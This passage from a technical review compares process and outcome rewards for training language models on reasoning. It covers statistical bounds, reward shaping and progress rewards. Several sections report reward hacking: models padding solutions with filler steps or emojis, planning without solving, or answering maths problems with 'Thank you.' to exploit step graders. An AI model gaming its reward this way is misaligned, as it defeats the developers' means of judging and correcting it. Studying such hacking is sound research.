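where C is the state-action concentrability, M is the number of candidate scoring rules, and n is the number of old solutions. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about 2.8, and it takes eight times as much data to bring it back down. They conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the learning algorithms and not a shortage of information in the outcomes. They also prove that a policy's advantage function, which compares a step with that policy's average step from the same point, can serve as an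 ideal process reward.

According to the paper, outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon, H, is the number of steps. This rules out a gap that grows exponentially with H, but a polynomial gap can still require much more data. The H³ term in the data bound is 8,000 at 20 steps and 8 million at 200. The bound is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be much lower. The theorem also assumes that the correct scoring rule is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best fit, however much computation the search takes.

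Coverage is a bigger difficulty for language models. In the 20-step example, single-step coverage was good because different solutions passed through the same states. But a language model's next line can depend on everything it has written. If the state is the entire text, two solutions that differ in their first line never share a state again, and by the last step the single-step ratio is also about a million. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, because the usual guarantees for process rewards depend on the same ratio. But both guarantees may require an impossible amount of data. They are useful only if many different texts count as the same state, as when two derivations reach the same equation and the earlier steps no longer matter.

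For the question of soundness, the theorem's most important assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step scores. If the outcome is whether the answer is right, the fitted scores measure how much each step contributes to a right answer. An unsound step that never affects the answer doesn't change the total. In the fraction problem, attempt B contains a false line but has the same total as the flawless attempt A. If the model always ignores such lines, the learner can't discover that they are bad from any number of answers. To learn soundness by this method, the learner would need totals that count sound steps, which an answer key doesn't provide. The theorem supports the claim that answers are enough for learning to give right answers, but it leaves open whether they are enough for learning to reason soundly.

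### When a verdict on the whole is too little

More recently, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, bounded the number of old solutions needed to learn from totals alone. In their setting, each step earns up to 1 point, so totals run from 0 to H, and the recorded totals can be noisy. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one using a number of old solutions proportional to H⁴C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound of Jia and colleagues, rescaled to the same range of totals, has H⁵ in place of H⁴.

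They also proved that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even when the coverage ratio is at most 2, each step offers only two options, and every action has a predictable effect. Learning from totals requires an extra factor of H compared with learning from step scores, which at 20 steps means something like 20 times as many solutions. A developer might gladly accept this, because grading 20 steps can easily cost 20 times as much as checking one answer.

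The result is very different when a solution succeeds only if every step succeeds, which makes the outcome the product of the step scores rather than their sum. Here, Ren and Xie proved that a learner may need a number of solutions proportional to 2^H, even with good coverage and predictable effects. A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why. Only one of about a million settings opens it, and a setting with 19 switches right fails just like one with none right. If each switch clicked when set correctly, 20 tests would be enough.

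In many mathematical solutions, one uncorrected error can ruin the answer, but a trained language model starts out better than random guessing. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, it completes about 12% of its solutions correctly, which gives an outcome reward plenty to reinforce. At 70% per step, it completes about 1 in 1,250, and at 50%, about 1 in a million. Whether a model can learn enough from answers alone therefore depends heavily on how good it already is.

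Parity is the standard example of a task that is hard to learn from answers alone. The model gets a row of 0s and 1s and must output whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for the row 1 0 1 1 0 is "odd", because all three contain a 1.

Gradient methods train a model by making many small changes, each in the direction that improves its average score. Here a nearly correct choice of positions scores no better than any other wrong choice. If the model uses only the first and third positions, it gives the right answer exactly when the fourth contains a 0, on 16 of the 32 possible rows. Every other wrong choice is also right on exactly half the rows. With 100 positions, there are about 10³⁰ possible choices, and rewarding the answer gives training almost no direction towards the right one.

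Intermediate steps make the problem easy. Suppose each training example also gives the running result after each secret position, which for the row above is odd, even, odd. The first result always matches the first secret position, while any other position matches it only half the time, so a few examples are enough to identify the right one. The second result depends on the first and one new position, which the learner can find in the same way. With 50 secret positions out of 100, the learner has to consider at most 5,000 simple possibilities. In 2022, Wies, Levine and Shashua proved more generally that supervising intermediate results can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable by gradient methods if the task breaks down into a manageable number of simple parts.

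This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which is about how many examples are needed and puts no limit on the search for the best fit. In parity, each answer gives an equation about which positions are secret. Slightly more than 100 random rows will usually determine all 100 unknowns, and a standard method for solving simultaneous equations finds them quickly. The answers therefore contain enough information, but gradient training can't extract it. Jia and colleagues attribute any advantage of process supervision to algorithmic weakness, and this is an extreme case of it.

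The parity result bears only indirectly on the choice between rewards. Its training examples contain correct steps for the model to imitate, whereas a process reward grades the steps the model writes itself. A model that never writes a useful step gains little from having its steps graded. Parity also gives unusually little feedback, because partial understanding brings no reward, whereas a model that half understands algebra gets some algebra problems right.

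The DeepSeek team's failures with smaller models suggest that starting ability matters in practice too. When the team trained general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters on outcome rewards, neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, while models with 32 billion parameters or more did. But a small model could still learn from outcome rewards if it started with enough mathematical skill. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after outcome training, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained in the ordinary way.

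### A comparison across fourteen subjects

Most evidence in favour of step grades comes from mathematics, where steps are comparatively easy to judge. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage extends to other subjects, using MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test covering 14 areas, including law, health and history. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each training question and 128 to each test question, and a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the steps.

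They compared outcome reward models with process reward models, building a plain version of each that outputs scores directly and a critiquing version that writes out an assessment before its verdict. All four started from the same base model and chose among the same solutions in best-of-N selection. The plain process reward model based its score for a whole solution on the weakest step. The critiquing one based its score on a final verdict, which rejected any solution with a faulty step.

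In mathematics, where people labeled the steps, the plain process reward model beat the plain outcome reward model, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Both critiquing versions did better than the plain ones, with the outcome version slightly ahead. Across the 14 subjects, the two plain versions performed about equally well, the critiquing process reward model did worse, and the critiquing outcome reward model did best. Lee and colleagues found the same ranking with a smaller base model and when they combined solutions from five different models.

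Part of the explanation is that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. In a mathematics benchmark with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contained at least one wrong step but still reached the right answer. Process reward models were especially poor at identifying these answers as right. Their training data stopped at the first error because everything after it was assumed to be wrong, so they never learned to credit a recovery. A larger base model made outcome reward models better at crediting recoveries and process reward models worse.

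When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome reward models' performance dropped sharply, so the models weren't just recognising familiar answers. They had learned to use the reasoning without any labels for it, like the outcome reward model in DeepMind's 2022 study.

A process reward model is also more likely to reject a long solution by mistake, because it has more steps to misjudge. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and rejecting one step means rejecting the whole solution. It then accepts 90% of flawless five-step solutions, but only 36% of flawless fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how errors vary between steps, a process reward model's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome reward model, they prove that this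 error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length.

The table shows how each grader's gain over a majority vote varied with a subject's average solution length, and how long the grader took per solution.

| Grader | Correlation between length and gain | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain outcome reward model | +0.316 | 0.0005 |
| Plain process reward model | −0.058 | 0.0005 |
| Critiquing outcome reward model | +0.399 | 0.0571 |
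| Critiquing process reward model | −0.608 | 0.0306 |

The signs of the correlations fit the theory, but with only 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the critiquing process reward model does, and that model was also handicapped by its training data. The researchers kept a critique only if every step verdict matched the labels up to the first error, and critiques of long solutions seldom did. This left 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the critiquing outcome reward model, and they were much shorter than the solutions the model later had to judge. Better labels from another model and a looser filter let more examples through but didn't improve its performance.

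The mathematics labels came from people and the others from a model, so the process reward models may have lost their lead outside mathematics because the labels were worse, not because the subjects were different. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the human labels, the plain process reward model deteriorated quickly. That supports the complaint that good step labels are expensive outside mathematics, but it doesn't show that they would be useless there.

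The scoring also favoured the outcome reward models, because a grader got credit only for choosing right answers. The 15.3% of solutions with a wrong step and a right answer include lucky guesses as well as real recoveries. When a process reward model correctly rejects a lucky guess for its bad reasoning, this test counts the rejection as a mistake. That standard is appropriate for a developer who cares only about final accuracy, but one who wants sound reasoning needs a grader that does not penalise mistakes the model corrected and does penalise uncorrected mistakes that happened not to change the answer.

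The timings show that once the grader exists, grading steps needn't take more computing than grading answers. The two plain versions were equally fast because each reads a solution in a single pass. Writing critiques took much longer, about 60 times as long as plain grading for the process version and 114 times for the outcome version. The process version that wrote critiques was quicker because it stopped at the first error it found, so it never read the recovery. Lee and colleagues still recommend the plain process reward model for short solutions with clean labels and little time for grading.

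## The case for rewarding progress instead of soundness

The process reward models in that comparison learned to judge whether each step was correct. Some researchers think a step should instead earn reward for raising the chance of a right answer, whether or not the step is valid. If they are right, a process reward that lowers accuracy may do so because it rewards correctness instead of progress.

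Suppose a model has to find the real number x for which x³ + x = 30, and it succeeds 30% of the time. It might begin by rearranging the equation: "So x³ + x − 30 = 0." This is valid, but its chance of success stays at 0.30. Or it might begin with a guess: "x must be a whole number, so test the small ones." Nothing in the problem implies that x is whole. But the guess raises the chance of success to 0.60, because the model often goes on to try 3 and finds that 27 + 3 = 30. (Other opening lines lower its chances, which is why the average is only 0.30.)

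| Next line | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Soundness reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Yes | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess | No | 0.60 | 0 | +0.30 |

Rewarding progress and rewarding soundness push the model in opposite directions, but the conflict depends partly on wording. "Test small whole numbers in case one works" makes no false claim and would probably help as much as an unsound line, so a soundness reward might only teach the model to present its guesses as guesses. The soundness reward lowers accuracy when no sound line helps as much as the unsound one, or when the model can't find one that does.

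### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate steps led to unintended behavior long before language models. In a case from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist received a reward for approaching its destination but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every situation a number. For a language model, the situation is the problem plus the text so far. Each step then earns its ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

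r′ₜ = rₜ + βΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

Here sₜ is the text before step t, sₜ₊₁ is the text after it, and β is the rate at which training discounts later rewards. The potential after the final step must be 0. With β = 1, the added terms for a solution of T steps are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T)] = −Φ(s₁).

Every potential except the starting one is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The starting potential depends only on the question, so shaping changes the total reward for every solution by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. A cyclist trained this way would lose the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it rode away again. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 proof to describe all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

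The table applies shaping to the example, using the model's chance of success as the potential. The chances after the second step are invented.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Final step, including outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then right answer | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 | 0.95 − 0.60 = +0.35 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 0.70 |
| Guess, then wrong answer | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | −0.30 |
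| Rearrangement, then right answer | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60 | 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 | 0.70 |

The guess now receives its 0.30 immediately, even in the attempt that later fails, but right answers still receive exactly 1 more than wrong ones, as under the outcome reward. A fixed bonus for each valid step doesn't guarantee that difference, because nothing cancels the bonus and adding valid steps increases the total reward.

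Shaping also has no effect if training gives every token the total reward for the whole attempt. All attempts at a problem share the same starting potential, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the outcome reward. Shaping can help only if training scores each step by the rewards that come after it. Even then, the benefit may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed for a running humanoid robot.

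### When maximising process reward also maximises the outcome

Many process rewards do not take the form of a change in potential. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for when such a reward is harmless. For any text so far, h, let A_out(h) be the set of next steps that offer the best chance of a right answer. Let A_S(h) be the set of next steps that offer the highest total process reward from that point on. Both assume that the model continues in the best way for the reward in question. Every policy that maximises the process reward also maximises the outcome if and only if

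A_S(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h.

Any step with the highest process reward must also be among the best for the outcome. The two rewards can otherwise rank steps differently, including the bad ones. If a good step and a bad one tie for the highest process reward, the condition fails because the model could choose either.

In the example, suppose that 0.30 and 0.60 are the best chances of success after the rearrangement and the guess, that no other line does better, and that both routes continue with the same number of valid steps. The rearrangement then leads to the highest soundness total, so the condition fails. A model that perfectly maximised soundness would succeed 30% of the time instead of 60%. The shaped progress reward satisfies the condition. So does the outcome reward plus a bonus, b, for a valid first line, as long as b is less than 0.30, because the rearrangement is worth 0.30 +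 b and the guess is worth 0.60.

Wu and colleagues also show how much error in the process values is safe. If the true value of the best step exceeds that of every worse step by at least some margin, errors smaller than half that margin can't change which step is chosen. The margin here is 0.30, so errors below 0.15 don't affect the choice.

One test of the condition used a task in which a small model pays for noisy clues about a hidden target and then names it. Models trained on the outcome behaved most like the best policy, which could be calculated exactly. Models trained on a one-step process reward, which scored each clue by how much it helped immediately, behaved most like a short-sighted rule that ignores what later clues could add. Suppose the question is whether two hidden switches match. Looking at one switch leaves the chance of a right answer at 0.5, so the first look has no value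 under a short-sighted rule, even though two looks would settle the question.

The researchers then varied how much credit a step received for later progress, from none (0) to all of it (1). Between 0.50 and 0.70, the trained models switched from mostly making the short-sighted choice to mostly making the best one. The process reward stopped breaking the condition on the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when given the task in words. The results are averages over five training runs, but the tasks are small and the steps are requests for information, not written arguments. Still, the results show that rewarding progress one step at a time can also favour the wrong step.

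### Measuring progress with a second model

The best-known experiments on progress rewards are in *Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues. The paper reports that earlier process reward models with automatically generated labels had beaten outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

They distinguish two ways to score a step. Its Q-value is the chance that a given policy finishes correctly after the step. Its advantage is how much the step changes that chance, which measures progress. Suppose a search can keep two partial solutions, and the model's chance of success is 0.60 from the first and 0.30 from the second. One possible next step lowers the first to 0.55, and another raises the second to 0.50. Q-values favour the step that lowered the chance of success. Since 0.55 is still better than 0.50, the reason to keep the second solution is to preserve a different approach. They therefore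 combine the two scores.

Rewarding the trained model for its own progress adds nothing, because standard training already compares each result with what the model could expect. On problems it almost never solves, its measured progress is also close to zero for nearly every step. The researchers therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover. It tries to finish the solution from just before a step and from just after it, and the difference in its success rate is the step's progress. A grader learns to predict these differences. Each step's score is

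Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the trained model's chance of success after taking step a from text s, A^μ is the progress that the step makes for the prover, and α is a weight.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. If it always fails or always succeeds, its success rate is the same after a good step as after a bad one. When the researchers used a strong prover's Q-values as rewards, the trained model learned only to restate the question. The prover could solve the problem after any restatement, so every restatement earned a high score.

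One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give it K attempts and count it as successful if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the measured progress for a step on a hard problem and for the guess in the example.

| Attempts, K | Step that raises p from 0.02 to 0.05 | Step that raises p from 0.30 to 0.60 |
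|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.00001 |

More attempts make progress on the hard problem look larger but hide it on the easier one. Four attempts (K = 4) show progress on both, and that setting also worked best in the researchers' searches with their smallest model. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's scores vary more across the model's likely steps, and smaller when those scores conflict too much with the model's own chances of success. A prover can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the model it helps to train.

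An artificial task shows why this could matter. As with the combination lock in the last section, the model earned a reward only if its output contained a hidden sequence. With a suitable prover, the model reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds of training, while the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Provers much weaker or stronger than the suitable range gave almost no signal.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH competition problems. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and the grader decides which to keep. Beam search with the progress grader was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N selection with an outcome reward model, and it needed between a fifth and two thirds of the computation to reach the same accuracy. But that comparison changes both the search method and the grader.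 Changing only the grader, with best-of-N selection, gave the 9-billion-parameter model a gain of about 4%. Without the prover's progress in the score, beam search needed eight times as much computation for the same performance.

Progress rewards also helped in reinforcement learning, which was tried on the two smaller models. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although each soon became stronger than its prover. Models trained on progress also produced more varied solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, while the one trained on progress solved more than either.

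In the terms used here, this is a negative tax for rewarding progress, but the sample count understates the compute used. Training the grader requires many completions from many points in many solutions, and a comparison on equal budgets would have to count them. The models were also small and weak by today's standards, and the outcome-trained ones may have struggled because they seldom found right answers. Progress rewards should help less when a model already succeeds often.

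### Why advantages are safer than Q-values

Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages can serve as an ideal process reward. In their proof, the total that a policy can expect to earn from a reference policy's advantages is its own expected outcome minus the reference policy's. Since the reference policy's expected outcome is fixed, maximising the total also maximises the policy's own expected outcome. This is potential-based shaping again, with the reference policy's expected outcome as the potential.

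Q-values have no such guarantee, as a two-step example from the paper shows. The first step leads to b or c and earns nothing. From b, the better second step earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. From c, the better one earns 2/3 and the worse one earns 1/2. The reference policy goes to b, and it always takes the worse second step from either b or c.

| Route, taking the better second step | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
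|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Rewarding steps by their Q-values favours the route through c, which loses a third of the available reward. The model receives 1/2 for reaching c, because the reference policy could earn that much from there, and receives the same 1/2 again when the second step collects it. Using advantages avoids this double counting because each step is rewarded only for the change it makes in expected reward.

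The theorem holds for any reference policy, but Setlur and colleagues found that most make poor provers. Both can be true because a safe reward isn't necessarily useful. For example, if the prover always fails, every step before the answer scores zero, leaving only an ordinary outcome reward. The theorem also assumes that the grader estimates advantages accurately. The possible loss grows with the size of the grader's errors and the number of steps.

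The guarantee doesn't fully cover the training method in *Rewarding Progress*, either. It applies when a step gets credit for all the progress that follows from it, but the formula above credits a step only for the prover's progress at that step. If the step got credit for later progress too, the terms would cancel and the prover would add nothing to the average direction of training. The method therefore has to give up the guarantee to push training further towards promising steps. The Q^π term reduces the risk by keeping the trained model's own success in the score.

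### Step labels worked out from final answers

Progress rewards appeal to developers partly because they don't require people to judge steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2024), an influential early example, has a model complete each partial solution several times and labels the latest step by how many completions reach the known answer. A soft label is the proportion that do, and a hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

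Cui, Yuan and colleagues avoid these extra completions in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). Their grader is a language model trained only on whether whole solutions reach the right answer. To reward a step, they divide the probability the grader gives its text by the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and the reward is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio. A step whose probability doubled in training gets a positive reward, and one whose probability halved gets an equally large negative reward. The step rewards add up to the score for the whole solution.

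*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that step labels derived from final answers are often wrong about soundness. A mistake gets a good label if the model later corrects it, and a sound step gets a bad one if the model blunders afterwards. A hard label is 1 if any completion from the step reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. With eight completions, a false step from which the model recovers only 10% of the time gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A sound step from which the model reaches the right answer only 5% of the time gets a 0 with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

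When Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements, the two agreed on only 61–67% of steps. Using a bigger model to write the completions didn't reliably help, perhaps because better models recover from more mistakes. One grader trained on such labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37, and 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

In their remedy, another model first checks each successful completion for an explicit correction of the step in question. A completion that contains one counts as a failure for that step. The grader then trains on the new labels, replaces those that differ greatly from its own predictions, and trains again. The table gives each grader's score for telling faulty solutions from correct ones on a human-labeled benchmark, and its accuracy in choosing among eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model.

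| Grader | Error-detection score | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 31.5 | 71.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, later version | 31.3 | 74.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, original labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, allowing for self-correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, full method | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Making the labels closer to soundness improved the choice of answers by 4.4 points, but this isn't clear evidence against rewarding progress, because the hard labels used for comparison measure neither soundness nor progress well. In the example with x³ + x = 30, eight completions would produce a hard label of 1 for the rearrangement 94% of the time and for the guess 99.9% of the time, hiding the difference between them.

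The practical gain was also modest. Taking the model's single most predictable solution gave the right answer 72.7% of the time. The grader with the original labels did worse than that, and the best grader only matched a majority vote, at 75.8%. The grader from Cui and colleagues was no better than *Math-Shepherd* at detecting errors but chose right answers more often. Xie and colleagues did not test their graders in reinforcement learning.

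Whether these labels count as noisy depends on what the developer wants to reward. Xie and colleagues treat correctness as a property of the step itself, so it shouldn't depend on which model continues from that step. Progress does depend on the model, because a hint that helps a beginner may do nothing for an expert. If a model reliably corrects a certain mistake, a high Q-value after that mistake accurately predicts success but is a poor measure of whether the step was correct.

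### Better answers without sounder reasoning

Progress rewards may raise accuracy without making the reasoning any sounder. Setlur and colleagues judged their models by final answers, and argue that a model may need to write trivial or incorrect steps on the way to a solution. Their gains are evidence that more detailed feedback can help a model find right answers, but not that better reasoning produced the improvement.

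One theoretical reason for doubt is that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies under the outcome reward, including any that reach right answers by bad reasoning. A false line that the model ignores, like the one in attempt B, makes no progress but isn't penalised. A miracle step can earn a reward that few sound steps could match. If a model with a 0.30 chance of success suddenly writes down a memorised answer, its chance rises to almost 1, and the step earns about +0.70.

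A separate prover might filter out some bad steps. For example, the false warning about odd denominators might make one model more careful and have no effect on another, so it would earn little reward if it didn't affect the prover. But a separate prover wouldn't filter out a memorised answer, because the answer helps any prover that reads it.

A developer who wants sound reasoning could instead make the final reward require both a right answer and a sound derivation. Shaping preserves the best policies for any final reward, including this one. The potential would then be the chance of finishing with both. Writing "x must be a whole number" would lower that chance by adding an unsupported claim to the solution, while "test whole numbers in case one works" could raise it. To finish soundly, the model would also have to show that 3 is the only real solution, for example by noting that x³ +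 x always increases with x. A grader would have to judge the reasoning in every completion used to measure progress, which takes more work than checking answers alone.

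## Whether a grader of steps holds up under training

Whether a developer rewards soundness or progress, a grader has to score the steps, and it will sometimes be wrong. A grader that is good at choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues' was, can still lead to reward hacking when used in training, as the DeepSeek-R1 team found. The views differ on whether developers can prevent this with little enough effort for step rewards to be worthwhile.

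### Filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and gave it 5 points for each right answer. In one version, they also added a score between 0 and 1 for every step, from a process reward model trained on labels derived from final answers.

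Under these rules, six easy steps at 0.9 each earn 5.4 points, more than a right answer earns. The model learned to exploit this. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), then a long run of steps that were each a single word or emoji. The whole response earned 146.42. The grader gave these last steps only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but any positive score adds to the sum, so the fault lay partly in the grader and partly in adding up its scores.

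The table shows accuracy on the MATH competition problems when the model gives the solution it is most likely to produce. Clipping and differencing are the researchers' two fixes.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% |
| Right answer + outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Right answer + step scores | 11.16% |
| Right answer + clipped step scores | 30.30% |
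| Right answer + differenced step scores | 30.68% |
| Right answer + step scores with both repairs | 31.44% |

Adding raw step scores made the model much worse than it was before training. The 11.16% accuracy is from the end of the first pass through the data, because accuracy fell further after that, while most other results are from the end of the fifth. The loss in accuracy was therefore at least 19 percentage points. The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates whether an answer is correct, which the answer key already determines.

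Clipping replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.9 or more earns nothing and a step that scores 0.2 loses 0.7. Extra steps can no longer raise the total. They can lower it, so clipping gives the model a mild reason to write fewer steps.

Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the answer reward covers it. In a four-step solution, the total is (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁. The rewards from any later step onward likewise add up to that step's own score. Each step therefore gets credit for its own quality and for the final answer, but not for how many steps follow it. This resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but lacks its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A high-scoring first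 step can still earn up to 1 point, compared with 5 for a right answer.

With both repairs, the tax was −0.86 points. The repaired reward also beat the answer-only reward on almost every measure across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. These gains are small next to the harm the repairs prevented.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the trouble to a mismatch between selection and training. In best-of-N selection, researchers often score a solution by its weakest step, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. Cheng and colleagues carried the weakest-step rule over to training. If w is the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

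G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

For a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, each of the first three steps gets 0.2 and the fourth gets nothing. The early steps share the blame because they led to the bad one. In practice, the researchers multiply each score by a weight,

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the example totals 0.202.

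They trained their grader on the human step labels that OpenAI had released and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. The grader had scored the planning at the start of a solution higher than the calculations that followed, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average over five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead of the sum, training with the same grader raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Methods that used step scores also reached the answer-only model's accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps, though they used more than 30% of the computing because the grader has to read every solution.

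The table applies each way of combining scores to four imaginary responses. A filler step here does nothing to solve the problem, but the grader scores it at 0.9.

| Response | Sum | Product | Minimum | Clipped at 0.9 | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Four useful steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ten filler steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
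| One filler step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks ten filler steps far above a flawless solution, and the product ranks a single filler step above everything else. The minimum gives filler the same score as the flawless solution, and all three rank ten filler steps above a real attempt with one mistake. But the minimum limits the reward for any amount of filler to 0.9, which makes checking the answer effective. With one extra point for a right answer, the flawless solution scores 1.9 under the minimum and filler still scores 0.9. Under the sum, the flawless solution scores 4.6 and the ten filler steps score 9.0, so the model would still get more reward by writing filler.

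When Cheng and colleagues trained on the minimum alone, with no answer key, reward hacking still began at around step 270. The model replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Their grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark scores well even if nothing follows it.

Supplying answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. But nearly all of the 5-point lead over answer-only training came from a 40-question competition test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for answer-only training. The results also come from the best version saved during training, with one solution per question. For two other models, the combined reward led by about 4 and 3 points, which is better evidence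 that it modestly improves accuracy.

An answer check also misses some bad solutions. When the researchers doubled the weight on step scores, the model began to write very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, the step grader didn't mark them down, and the run collapsed within five training steps.

### A perfect grader and several imperfect ones

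In mathematics experiments, nobody knows the true quality of every step, so researchers usually infer hacking from a fall in accuracy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of the reasoning exactly.

In this task, an ordered list of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the decision for each one. The model being trained explains a decision by naming the features responsible. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features take, and minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. For example, if a rule blocks guests from deleting files, the user's role and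 the tool may together form a minimal sufficient set.

The exact reward is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision, P, is the share of the features an explanation names that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation covers. If a decision depends on three features, an explanation that names just those three scores 1. One that names those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. A lenient grader that checks only whether the named features are sufficient gives both explanations full marks.

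The researchers built seven kinds of flawed grader. Before training, they measured selection error for most of the graders, the probability that a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each grader. The exact grader also scored every explanation, but its scores were not used in training. The true quality of the model's explanations was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

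| Grader used for training | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
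| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

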